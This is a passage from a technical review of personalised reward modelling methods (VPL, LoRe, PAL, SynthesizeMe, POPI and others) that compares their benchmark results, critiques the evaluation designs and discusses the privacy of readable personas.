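| VPL | 75.3 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 100.0 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

On four types, VPL did no better than a model that knew nothing about the user, as one would expect after a collapse. The remedy gained about five points. On *Pets*, it raised VPL's 75% to a perfect score. (The 75% is hard to reconcile with a complete collapse on that dataset, because a model that ignored z should score about 61%.)

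In the two-type column, 91% of VPL's units were active, yet its accuracy was practically the same as the unconditioned model's. The encoder distinguished between users, but not in a way that helped the reward model predict their choices.

The method is named for its swap penalty, but other parts of it matter more. On the four-type data, adding only the swap penalty to VPL left accuracy at 57.2% with no active units. Adding only the reshaped distribution gave 59.1%, and adding both gave 62.1%. The reshaped distribution and the new way of applying z, without the swap penalty, also gave 62.1%. When answers were unreliable, the new way of applying z mattered most. With a quarter of the preferences reversed and the smaller Llama model, the full method scored 61.4%. Removing the new way of applying z cut this to 58.1%, and removing the swap penalty as well lowered it to 56.9% and brought back the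 collapse.

The gain also depends on having enough choices from each user. When each user supplied only two to four pairs, the remedy scored 58.1% with the smaller model, compared with 56.9% for the unconditioned model. A service that adapts after two or three choices would see little of the five-point improvement.

All the users in the two-type and four-type columns are rules applied to GPT-4's ratings, so none of the preferences come from people. The 62.2% accuracy measures how well the model predicts choices based on one of four rating scales. It may be a poor guide to how well the model would predict the choices of people, who weigh several qualities at once and change their minds. The figures also can't be compared with those of Poddar and colleagues, because Kim and Kim used a much larger version of the data, on which an unconditioned model scores 62.6% for two types instead of about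 50%.

### LoRe: weights on shared reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, do without the encoder. Their method, low-rank reward modelling, learns a small number B of reward functions for everybody and gives each user i a weight on each function:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB · R_B(x, y)

A user's weights are never negative and add up to 1. They are the whole of the user vector.

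LoRe adapts an idea from recommender systems. A film service's ratings form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, and most cells are empty. If tastes follow a few common patterns, every row is a mixture of a few basic rows, and the service can estimate the missing cells. A chatbot would need a column for every possible prompt and response, which is far too many. LoRe therefore replaces the columns with functions. It learns a linear map from an existing reward model's 4,096-number embedding to B scores.

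Suppose two shared functions score each response, one for brevity and one for detail. Response A gets the scores (1, 0) and response B gets (0, 1). A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) gives A a reward of 0.8 and B a reward of 0.2. The gap is 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so the model predicts that this user prefers A about 65% of the time. With the same scores, a user with weights (0.2, 0.8) has a gap of −0.6 and is predicted to prefer A about 35% of the time.

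Because the weights can't be negative, the model can't directly represent a user's dislike of something that a function rewards. To represent people who hate long answers, it needs a function that rewards short ones. The weights also can't make a user more decisive than the shared scores allow. In this example, even a user with weights (1, 0) prefers A only 73% of the time. If people's choices are more consistent than that, training has to make the shared scores larger.

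To add a new user, LoRe keeps the shared functions fixed and finds the weights that best explain the user's choices. This is a small calculation with a single best value for the loss, so it avoids the kind of training failure that affects VPL's encoder. The weights can still be imprecise. If a new user makes ten choices between pairs like A and B and picks the brief response seven times, the best-fitting weight on brevity is 0.92. Six brief picks give 0.70 and five give 0.50, so one different choice moves the weight by about 0.2.

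Good predictions don't justify reading the weights as a description of the person, such as "80% brevity", because different functions can produce the same predictions. Suppose the only two users have the weights above. One new function could be 80% of the brevity score plus 20% of the detail score, and another could reverse the proportions. If each user has a weight of 1 on the matching function, every prediction stays the same, but neither function measures a single quality. To find out what a learned function measures, someone has to examine the responses it scores highly.

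Bose and colleagues tested how well LoRe predicts users' choices, but not whether it improves a model's writing. To tailor writing to a user, they suggest training one language model for each shared function and combining the models according to the user's weights.

### Close relatives of LoRe

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, published a month before LoRe, uses the same kind of weighted sum and also fits a new user's weights by optimisation.

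*PAL* (2024) uses distance instead of weighted scores. It represents a user as an ideal point, a weighted mixture of a few prototype points learned from all users, and predicts that the user will prefer whichever response is closer to that point. Distance is a natural way to represent a preference for moderation. For example, if one direction in the space is length, a user's ideal point can be at medium length, far from both very short and very long answers. A weighted sum would need a separate function that peaks at medium length to represent the same preference.

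A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so it can represent someone who wants brevity for a recipe and detail for a medical question. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines LoRe's shared functions with an encoder like VPL's. Each choice produces a normal distribution, and the method merges these into one distribution for the user, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If one choice suggests a value of 1 with variance 1, and another suggests 3 with variance 0.5, the merged value is 2.33 with variance 0.33. Each shared function also has a distribution in the same space, and functions whose distributions are closer to the user's get more weight. The method therefore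 needs no optimisation for new users.

The method also shrinks a predicted reward gap when the shared functions disagree about a pair. In the example above, brevity favours A by 1 and detail favours B by 1. For the user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.54 and the predicted preference for A falls from 65% to 63%. The gap shrinks even if the weights are known exactly, so someone who has shown in a thousand choices that they value both brevity and detail gets the same correction as someone whose tastes are unclear.

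Lee and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than VPL, PAL, LoRe and reward factorization on the three datasets Bose and colleagues used, for both training users and unseen users.

### LoRe on unseen users

The table gives reward accuracy on unseen users, in percent, from the tests by Bose and colleagues. All four methods used the same embeddings.

| Unseen users | Choices from each | Unconditioned | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
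|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Simulated, moderately diverse | 9 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 93.6 |
| Simulated, nearly uniform | 9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Raters of summaries, 100 choices per training user | 50 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Raters of summaries, 150 choices per training user | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

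The simulated users come from the PersonalLLM dataset. Ten existing reward models scored eight responses to each prompt, and each simulated user has a random set of weights on those ten scores. The user's preferred response is the one with the highest weighted total, and the rejected response is the one with the lowest.

In this set-up, each user's taste is a weighted sum of shared reward functions, exactly as LoRe assumes. The test confirms that LoRe can recover such weights from nine choices, but not that people's tastes have this form. Pairing the best response with the worst also makes the choices easier, which helps explain why even an unconditioned model scores 86% or more.

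The 40 summary raters are real people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. Half were used for training and half were held out. With 100 choices from each training user, LoRe beat the unconditioned model by 6.2 points. With 150, its lead shrank to 2.4 points, because the unconditioned model improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by 0.5. The average rater had about 2,000 choices available for training, so the lead might have shrunk further if Bose and colleagues had used more of them.

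The most striking result came from PRISM, a collection of chats also used in the FSPO tests. With fewer than four choices per unseen user, LoRe gained ten points over the unconditioned model. That is surprisingly large, given how imprecise the weights were after ten choices in the example above. If every user had the same weights, LoRe would be an ordinary linear reward model, so the gain should come from differences between users' weights, unless LoRe's training also produced a better model for the average user. Giving users each other's weights would separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include this test. Later studies swap users' fitted vectors and compare methods more closely on real chat users.

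VPL's large gains with simulated users didn't carry over to real people. It beat an unconditioned model by 25 points on the two simulated user types made from GPT-4's ratings, but on the real people in this table, it ranged from 2.1 points better to 2.8 points worse. Its accuracy hardly rose when unseen users supplied more choices, because their vectors barely changed. Bose and colleagues didn't test for posterior collapse, but a collapsed encoder would behave much the same way.

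### How different the training users have to be

LoRe can learn a shared function only if people's choices reveal it. Suppose every training user weights brevity at 0.8 and detail at 0.2, and the learned functions overrate a response by 1 on brevity and underrate it by 4 on detail. The errors cancel, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the training users' choices can't reveal them. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the same errors make the response's reward 3 too low.

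Kang turns this idea into a theorem about rewards of LoRe's form. The measure is regret, the reward users lose when the learned model's top-ranked response isn't their true favourite. The system shows a user some responses, observes the choice, refits the model to all the choices so far, and moves on to the next user.

If the users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, the total regret of any learner that stays reasonably close to the starting language model grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. Users are diverse enough when their weights cover every direction in which an error in the shared functions could change a top-ranked response. A simpler sufficient condition is that the average of w wᵀ over users is invertible. With two shared functions, two users whose weights aren't proportional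 to each other are enough.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- There is a fixed, finite set of users, and their rewards are exactly weighted sums of shared functions.
- Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two options.
- The model's parameters are bounded, its rewards change smoothly with them, and the true rewards are among those it can represent.
- For each user and prompt, one response beats all the others by at least some fixed margin.

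The assumption of a margin is the hardest to accept for a language model, because moving a comma in a response barely changes its reward. Kang argues that people can't reliably judge such small differences, so it makes sense to treat near-identical responses as one.

The theorem's necessary condition is also weaker than it sounds. The lower bound grows logarithmically with the number of interactions, so going from a thousand to a million only doubles it. A shortage of diversity in this sense would therefore not by itself explain why some studies find no benefit from personalisation.

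Kang also proves that expected regret falls exponentially as the data grows in offline learning, where the model learns from a fixed set of past choices. That proof doesn't assume diversity. It uses only the other assumptions to show that any model with noticeably worse recommendations must also predict choices noticeably worse. The online proof needs the same fact but derives it from diversity. If the offline proof is right, the other assumptions already seem to guarantee diversity.

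The example with the cancelling errors suggests why. For a fixed set of users, an error that their choices can't reveal also doesn't affect their rewards. It does harm when a new user has different weights, and the theorem doesn't cover new users.

The simulations don't settle the question, because the online test used only a diverse population. Nearly all the regret in that test accrued at the start. It ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, or about 40,000 choices per user, while the people in PRISM supplied about four each.

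## SynthesizeMe: turning a user's choices into a written persona

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (June 2025), by Michael Ryan and colleagues at Stanford, introduces a method that turns a person's choices into a prompt containing a short persona and a few informative past examples. A language model reads this prompt before predicting which of two responses the person would prefer. Because the persona is in English, users can read it to find out what the system has inferred about them, whereas VPL's vector and LoRe's weights are lists of numbers that users can't interpret.

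### From choices to a persona

A single choice has many possible explanations. Someone who picks a long, friendly reply with a recipe in it may like length, warmth or recipes. SynthesizeMe therefore generates explanations and tests them.

The language model first sees one of the user's prompts with both responses. It guesses which response the user preferred and explains why, without knowing anything else about the user. If the guess is wrong, SynthesizeMe discards the explanation. It makes ten attempts, each with a different random subset of the user's choices, and keeps the set of surviving explanations that best helps the model predict some of the user's other choices, called the validation choices.

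The model then writes a persona from those explanations and the choices they explain. Finally, SynthesizeMe repeats the guessing with the persona in the prompt and keeps the past examples that best help the model predict the validation choices.

User 1118 in PRISM, one of the two datasets in the study, talked to chatbots about a kale salad, the television series *Welcome to Wrexham* and the social effects of organised religion. In the salad conversation, the user seems to have preferred a reply that went straight to the recipe. A model could explain that choice by a taste for practical detail or a dislike of small talk. Both explanations predict the choice correctly, so the model needs the user's other choices to tell which is better.

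The paper prints the personas that ten different models wrote for this user. They differ, so a few choices can evidently support several descriptions of the same person. Llama 3.2 3B described someone who leans towards comprehensive discussion. Llama 3.1 8B described someone who values efficiency over elaborate or overly detailed answers. Llama 3.3 70B described a person who likes detailed, practical information in a friendly tone and is interested in cooking, sport and travel.

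The validation choices are too few to narrow them down much. SynthesizeMe sets aside 20% of a user's choices for validation, which is one or two for the median user in the smaller dataset, who made seven. With two validation choices, a model guessing at random has a 94% chance of getting both right at least once in ten attempts.

Ryan and colleagues also used an automatic optimiser to improve the instruction for writing personas. It tried different wordings and example personas and kept the combination that best predicted the choices of a separate group of PRISM users. For Llama 8B, the chosen instruction has the model imagine being a detective on an eerie case. For Llama 70B, the instruction reads like a description of one particular person, who appreciates contemporary approaches, wants supportive guidance on art and social justice, and struggles with pessimism. The persona that Gemini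 2.5 Pro wrote for user 1118 opens with some of the same traits in nearly the same words, so those traits probably came from the instruction rather than from the user's choices.

### PersonalRewardBench

To test the method, Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from two collections of real people's choices. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask anything and pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, recruited people from many countries and focused on values and controversial subjects. Each participant had five or six conversations with various models and rated the competing replies from 1 to 100. Participants also wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model.

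Most of this data is unsuitable for studying individual taste, so the benchmark uses three filters:

| Filter | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions on which reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which five judge models disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

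The filter for reasonable disagreement used GPT-4o-mini to remove requests such as sorting a list of numbers. The last filter had five language models judge every pair in both orders, and removed the pairs on which all five agreed.

The last filter makes every score lower than it would be on ordinary conversations. Suppose a judge is right on 65 of 100 pairs, and all five models agree on the correct answer for 30 of those 65. If those 30 are removed, the judge is right on 35 of the remaining 70, which is no better than guessing. FSPO and LoRe reported results on PRISM before this benchmark existed, so their higher accuracies aren't comparable with the ones below.

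Half the users in the benchmark are test users. For each of them, the methods can use the earlier choices as context and must predict the last 30%.

### How much the persona adds

The table gives reward accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, with 95% intervals. In the first five rows, the model only reads a prompt and picks a response. The other rows use a trained reward model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
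|---|---|---|
| No user context | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 1.2 |
| Demographic prompt | – | 54.1 ± 1.2 |
| Memory list | 58.1 ± 4.1 | 54.2 ± 1.2 |
| SynthesizeMe, persona only | 59.2 ± 4.1 | 55.0 ± 1.2 |
| SynthesizeMe, persona and examples | 61.6 ± 4.0 | 55.2 ± 1.3 |
| GPO | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 56.5 ± 1.2 |
| PAL | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 |
| VPL | 54.9 ± 5.7 | 58.2 ± 1.8 |
| Finetuned reward model, no user context | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |
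| Finetuned reward model, persona | 67.3 ± 5.5 | 63.1 ± 1.7 |
| Finetuned reward model, persona and examples | 69.7 ± 5.3 | 62.7 ± 1.7 |

On Chatbot Arena, the full method raised accuracy by 7.9 points over the same model without context. The intervals barely overlap, but they may be too narrow because the percentages are consistent with 284 test pairs judged twice, once in each order, and two judgments of the same pair aren't independent. On PRISM, the gain was 2.4 points. The full method scored about one point higher there than a demographic prompt, which is within the margin of error, and three points lower than VPL.

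The memory list imitates ChatGPT's memory feature. After each past conversation, a model writes down one to five observations about the user, and the whole list goes into the prompt. With Llama 8B, this method achieved more than half of SynthesizeMe's gain on Chatbot Arena, but with Llama 3.2 3B, it scored slightly below the model without context on both datasets.

With Llama 70B, adding a persona to the user's past examples did not improve accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 62.0% with the examples, whether or not a persona was added. It was 53.7% with the persona alone, lower than the 56.7% without any context. On PRISM, adding a persona to the examples lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 57.0%. These 70B personas came from the original instruction, whereas the persona rows in the table use the optimised one, so a better-written persona might have helped.

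Other models gained less than Llama 8B did on Chatbot Arena. SynthesizeMe improved accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points in 12 of 14 tests on Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues point out that Google may have trained these models on the public Chatbot Arena data.

On Chatbot Arena, each extra choice from two to 15 added about 0.8 points. PRISM showed no such trend. Its users held only a few conversations, so extra choices often came from the same conversation and may have repeated information from earlier ones.

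### A finetuned reward model without user context

The finetuned reward model without user context beat every prompted method that used context, as well as GPO, PAL and VPL. It is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on other choices from the same dataset. On PRISM, it outperformed the prompted model without context by 11.5 points, nearly five times SynthesizeMe's gain. Learning what people on a platform generally prefer therefore helped much more than learning about the individual.

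Adding SynthesizeMe's prompts to this reward model made little difference. With both persona and examples, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on Chatbot Arena and fell by 1.6 on PRISM, both within the margin of error. Across three model sizes and two datasets, the best version with a persona beat the plain reward model in three of six cases, each time only slightly. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for prompted judges, and suggest finetuning a general reward model first when there is enough data.

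Differences in training data complicate the comparison. The plain reward model could train on the unfiltered data, about 23,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. GPO, PAL and VPL need users with enough choices to supply context, and the benchmark has only 23 such training users from Chatbot Arena and 280 from PRISM. Barreto and colleagues' error bound implies that having so few users would be a handicap. Personas were also scarce, since only 18% of the Chatbot Arena training pairs came with one.

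The last filter may also favour finetuned models. It removes pairs that are easy for prompted language models, and one of the five models used for filtering was Llama 3.3 70B, which Ryan and colleagues also tested. The finetuned reward models weren't used in the filtering, so more of the pairs that are easy for them may remain. This could exaggerate their lead over the prompted models, but it can't explain why adding a persona to a finetuned model helped so little.

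### Training the summarizer

SynthesizeMe tests its explanations but doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the persona. *RLPF* (2024) instead trained a model to summarize records of people's activity, such as the films they had watched. It rewarded the summarizer when another model could use its summary to predict what the person did next. Before training, the summaries sometimes mentioned popular films, such as *The Godfather*, that weren't in the user's history. Training made the summaries more coherent, but some invented details remained.

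*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a summarizer to improve written responses. The summarizer reads a user's past choices and writes a summary c, which a policy reads with each new prompt. The summarizer and policy both train on the DPO loss, with c given to the policy but not to the reference model.

A good summary can therefore lower the loss even if the policy's weights don't change. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy still has the same weights as the reference model. A summary that doesn't change the relative likelihood of the preferred and rejected responses leaves the loss at 0.69. One that makes the preferred response about 150 times likelier relative to the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.47, and one with the opposite effect raises it to 0.97.

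For each user, the summarizer writes eight summaries, and reinforcement learning makes those with a lower loss more likely. A penalty for drifting from the original summarizer helps keep the text readable. In an optional second stage, Chen and colleagues finetuned the policy to use the trained summaries.

POPI was tested on simulated users from the FSPO project. In the ELIX task, each user wants scientific explanations at one of five educational levels. In Review, users differ in the sentiment and length they want in media reviews, and in Roleplay, each user has a detailed persona. The summarizer received four past choices per user, or eight in Roleplay. Each method used Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how often GPT-4o, given the user's true persona, chose the method's response over one from the same model without tuning or context.

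| Context | Tokens added in ELIX | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw choices | 3,175 | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Summary from untrained summarizer | 536 | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| Summary from trained summarizer | 53 | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| Raw choices, finetuned policy | 3,175 | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| LoRe vector, finetuned policy | 1 | 51.0% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| Trained summary, finetuned policy | 53 | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

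Training the summarizer made a large difference on ELIX and Review, and brevity doesn't explain it. When Chen and colleagues told the untrained summarizer to be brief, its summaries shrank to 79 tokens, but its win rate on ELIX stayed at 47.5%.

Finetuning the policy raised reward accuracy on ELIX from 71.5% to 80.1% but left the win rate almost unchanged. Again, predicting a user's choices more accurately did not noticeably improve the responses.

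The summaries also worked with other models. Across eight models that had no part in the training, including Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, they won an average of 70.8% of comparisons on ELIX, against 63.1% for raw choices. Results with raw choices ranged from 27% with a one-billion-parameter Llama to 79% with DeepSeek-R1. A capable model can often work out what a user wants from the choices themselves, so current models may gain less from a summary than small ones do. On Roleplay, the trained summaries averaged only 52.6%.

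ELIX users are easy to summarise briefly, since a phrase such as "simple definitions for a child" covers nearly everything that matters about them. Roleplay users are more varied, and for them the trained summary barely improved reward accuracy until the policy was finetuned too. Real people are probably even harder to summarise, and the results on these three datasets involve no human judges.

PLUS, another method from 2025, also trains its summariser with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues explain that PLUS uses the summaries in a personalised reward model, whereas POPI optimises the responses directly. PLUS is therefore closer to SynthesizeMe in its purpose, but closer to POPI in how it is trained.

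Neither the POPI loss nor the RLPF reward measures whether a summary is true. They penalize an invented detail only if it makes the predictions worse. If most people who like one film also like *The Godfather*, wrongly adding it to the history of someone who likes that film could even improve the predictions.

### Raw profiles and inferred criteria

A user's history may contain only questions the person has asked, with no preference pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can use this kind of history. The benchmark, which is separate from PersonalRewardBench, has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to follow the list and another to avoid it.

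Putting a user's past questions directly into the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with training, in which the models learned to score a response to a prompt without any user history. They then trained a separate model, the planner, to read the history and the new question and write down what the user would probably want covered. Giving the reward models these inferred criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

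Unlike a persona, which stays the same, a planner writes new criteria for every question. That helps when a person's wishes depend on the subject, but it requires another inference for each question. POPI (Chen et al.), however, found only limited gains from rewriting the summary for each prompt.

The results were more mixed for reward models that Ma and colleagues finetuned themselves. With Llama 8B, adding a profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. With Llama 3B, it helped some methods and harmed others. According to the paper's appendix, the "without profile" version of some methods still received some user context, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the profile.

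The best reward model without a profile, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 72–76% depending on the subject. The same model scored 98–99% when given the user's true list of wishes. Good inference about the user could in principle close most of this gap. The benchmark isolates personal taste less cleanly than its designers claim, because a reward model can do better than chance by recognising the generally better answer. Human raters gave the preferred responses 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6.

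Ma and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts better responses. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 drafts from a small policy and to train that policy by reinforcement learning. A judge then scored the responses against the user's true wishes. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for picking drafts and 0.37 for training. The correlations were lower for PersonalRewardBench's two datasets, between 0.03 and 0.14.

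These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the benchmark faithfully predicts how well a reward model will guide a policy. With only six models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The least accurate reward model, InternLM2 1.8B, led to the second-best responses in both tests. None of the six received information about the user, so the check also doesn't test whether a conditioned reward improves responses.

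### Explicit personas and retrieved memories

Many assistants store what users have told them and retrieve whatever looks relevant to a new question. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with giving the model a complete persona. Its benchmark has 8,298 pairs of responses, and nine human evaluators decided which response in a pair suited the persona better and was more helpful. Language models then tried to pick the same response when given the persona, retrieved memories or no information about the user.

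The persona consistently gave the best results, while retrieved memories did about as well as no information. A search by topic can easily miss a fact that matters to many topics. Tao and colleagues describe a user from Northeast China who asks what to eat after skiing. The system retrieves notes about a weight-loss diet, because they concern food, but not the user's home region, which would have pointed to local dishes suited to the cold.

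However, the comparison is biased towards the persona. The researchers used the personas to write the personalised responses, and the human evaluators consulted them to choose the winners, so a model with the persona has the information that determined the right answer. A real assistant would first have to infer the persona from the same incomplete memories and would make mistakes. The result shows that accurate, explicit information about a user is useful, but not that a system can obtain it from the user's history.

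Some of the benchmark also requires little knowledge of the user. Choosing the response that a reward model rated as more verbose gave the right answer on 84% of the easy questions written for particular personas and 61% of the hard ones.

Together with the Llama 70B results, these tests suggest that the kind of history matters more than whether it is raw or summarised. SynthesizeMe's examples are also raw history, yet they helped more than its personas did. They show which of two responses a person preferred, and SynthesizeMe selects them for how well they predict other choices. Old questions and retrieved notes mostly show what interested a person, so the model has to guess how they would like a different question answered.

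### What readable text offers the user

A user can read a persona and object to it, which they can't do with a user vector. Ryan and colleagues argue that this transparency helps people understand and limit a personalised system's influence, and cite earlier research in which people trusted transparent recommender systems more. For example, a user could delete "prefers brief answers" and expect longer ones. However, none of these studies asked people to correct their personas, so it is unclear how often users would spot errors or how reliably an edit would change the responses.

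SynthesizeMe's examples could undermine such a correction. If a user deletes the line about brevity but the prompt still includes three past choices of brief answers, the model may keep writing briefly. An editable profile would also have to show users those examples and let them remove any that no longer reflect their preferences.

Readable personas may also seem more accurate than they are. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each PRISM user's persona with what that user had said they wanted from a language model. Of the personas generated with Llama 70B, 56% matched their own user, but 46–47% matched a randomly chosen user. Much of the text would therefore fit almost anyone. The most common themes in the Chatbot Arena personas, for example, were analytical depth, structured information and curiosity, which most people would say they value.

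Other details are specific but have little support. Some example personas in the optimised instructions give the user a name and an age, such as a 30-year-old called Alex, although the model saw only conversations and choices. A user can easily correct a wrong age, but vaguer claims about motives or personality are harder to dispute and can carry stereotypes like those that demographic prompts produce.

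The same readability exposes private facts. Anyone with access to user 1118's prompt can read what this person has discussed, including religion. The past examples reveal even more because they contain the conversations themselves. POPI's 53-token summaries disclose much less than 3,175 tokens of raw choices, but they are designed to work with any company's model, and using one with an outside service sends that company a description of the user.

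The instruction for writing personas can also leak information. The optimiser built it from PRISM users' data, and Ryan and colleagues published it for others to reuse. If its lines about pessimism and hopelessness describe a real participant, everyone who runs the method puts part of that person's profile into the prompt used to describe someone else.

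## The wrong-user test: does the model use the person's history or only its topic?

Context can improve a model's output even if the model has learned nothing about the person's tastes. The usual check is the wrong-user test, in which researchers give the model another person's history and measure how far its accuracy falls. But another person's history usually covers different subjects, so the fall could come from the change of person or the change of subject. ComPO's random-subreddit test has the same problem.

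Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* by replacing the user's history with others increasingly similar to it.

### Labelling the news

The main task comes from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalised language models. The model reads a news article and assigns it to one of 15 categories, such as politics or sports. The "users" are the people who wrote the articles, and each user's history is six other articles they wrote. The test set has 1,605 articles by 323 users. Always guessing the most common category would be right 47.6% of the time.

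Romanova and colleagues kept the weights of the language model, Qwen2.5-3B, fixed and trained an added module that compresses the history into eight vectors. One network turns each past article into an embedding, another reads the new article, and a third combines their outputs. The eight vectors go in front of the new article's text, and nine of the language model's 36 layers also read them directly.

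After training, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the history. They used four kinds of replacement:

- The history of a random user.
- The history of a similar user. They paired users so that the histories in each pair were as alike as possible overall. The average cosine similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.83 for random pairs .
- A composite of six articles by other users, chosen so that their average embedding is close to that of the user's own history (0.95).
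- A composite that also matches the category of each of the user's six articles, in order (0.94).

They also hid the history, replaced the articles with their category labels, and trained a separate model that never saw any history. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| What the model receives | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| Own history | 79.4% | – |
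| Composite matched on text and categories | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Composite matched on text | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| No history (model trained without it) | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| Own category labels only | 76.7% | 2.7 |
| Similar user's history | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| No history (hidden from the trained model) | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| Random user's history | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| Random user's category labels only | 68.0% | 11.4 |

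### Why the baseline matters

The user's own history adds 2.3, 4.8 or 10.1 points, depending on the comparison. The smallest figure is the best estimate of what personalisation adds, because it uses a model trained without histories as the baseline, and a developer who decided against personalisation would use that model. A model that has learned to rely on histories is in an unfamiliar situation when the history is hidden. It does 2.6 points worse than the model trained without histories, so using it as the baseline makes the benefit look about twice as large.

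The random swap overstates the benefit of the right history even more. A random user's history lowers accuracy to 7.9 points below the model trained without history, so about three-quarters of the 10.1-point gap is harm from the wrong history. The swap shows that the model's predictions depend on the history it receives, but gives little information about how much the right history helps.

Topic explains most of the effect. When the model received only six category labels, it did 8.7 points better with the user's own labels than with a random user's. That is 86% of the gap seen with full histories, although the model had never trained on labels alone. When given the text-matched composite, which was made entirely of other people's articles, the model did 1.1 points better than the model trained without history.

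The gain from showing the model the user's own history, rather than hiding it, also came entirely from articles whose category appeared in that history. The history raised accuracy by 9.7 points on those 850 articles and lowered it by 0.7 points on the other 755. Comparing the user's own history with a similar user's showed the same pattern. Accuracy was 9.6 points higher with the user's own history when only that history contained the right category, and 4.6 points lower when only the similar user's did. The model evidently leans towards the categories in whatever history it gets.

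Using the topic is reasonable, since someone who usually writes about politics has probably done so again. But if topic accounts for most of the benefit, a service might manage with a short list of each person's subjects instead of storing everything they have written, which would be cheaper and more private.

### The history as a key to a remembered user

A model overfits when it learns details of its training data that don't help with new cases. In this task, it can overfit by using a history to identify a user it remembers from training. The training data has about 25 labelled articles per user. If 20 of one writer's 25 articles are about politics, the model can learn to favour politics whenever it recognises her six-article history, without learning how to use histories in general. That would work on her next article but not for a writer who wasn't in the training data.

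Memorizing users would improve accuracy in the main experiment, because all 323 test users also appear in the training file. Predicting each user's most frequent training category is right 67.5% of the time. Predicting the most common category in the visible history is right only 43.6% of the time, less often than always guessing the most common category overall.

Romanova and colleagues therefore split the users in half, trained models on each half separately, and tested every model on both halves. The table shows how many points better the model did with the user's own history than with each alternative. The brackets give 95% intervals.

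| Alternative | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| History hidden | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite matched on text | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Composite matched on text and categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

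Using seen users' own histories instead of a similar user's improved performance by 3.2 points. For unseen users, the advantage was only 0.65 points, and the interval includes zero. Swapping in a random user's history still lowered performance for unseen users by 7.9 points. That figure alone would suggest that the model adapts well to new people, but hiding their histories lowered performance by just 0.8 points.

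Even the 0.8 may be too high, because Romanova and colleagues didn't train a model without history on each half. In the main experiment, such a model did 2.6 points better than one whose history was hidden. If the same held here, a model that had never used histories would serve unseen users better.

Another experiment shows how a model could use a history to identify the user. The researchers trained a model with each user's history replaced by that of one similar user, who stayed the same throughout training. It reached 78.9% accuracy, almost as good as the 79.4% of the model trained on the right histories. When they gave it the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model may have learned which replacement history went with which user. It may also have learned something useful from the articles in the replacement histories, which resembled the users' own. The experiment can't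 separate these explanations.

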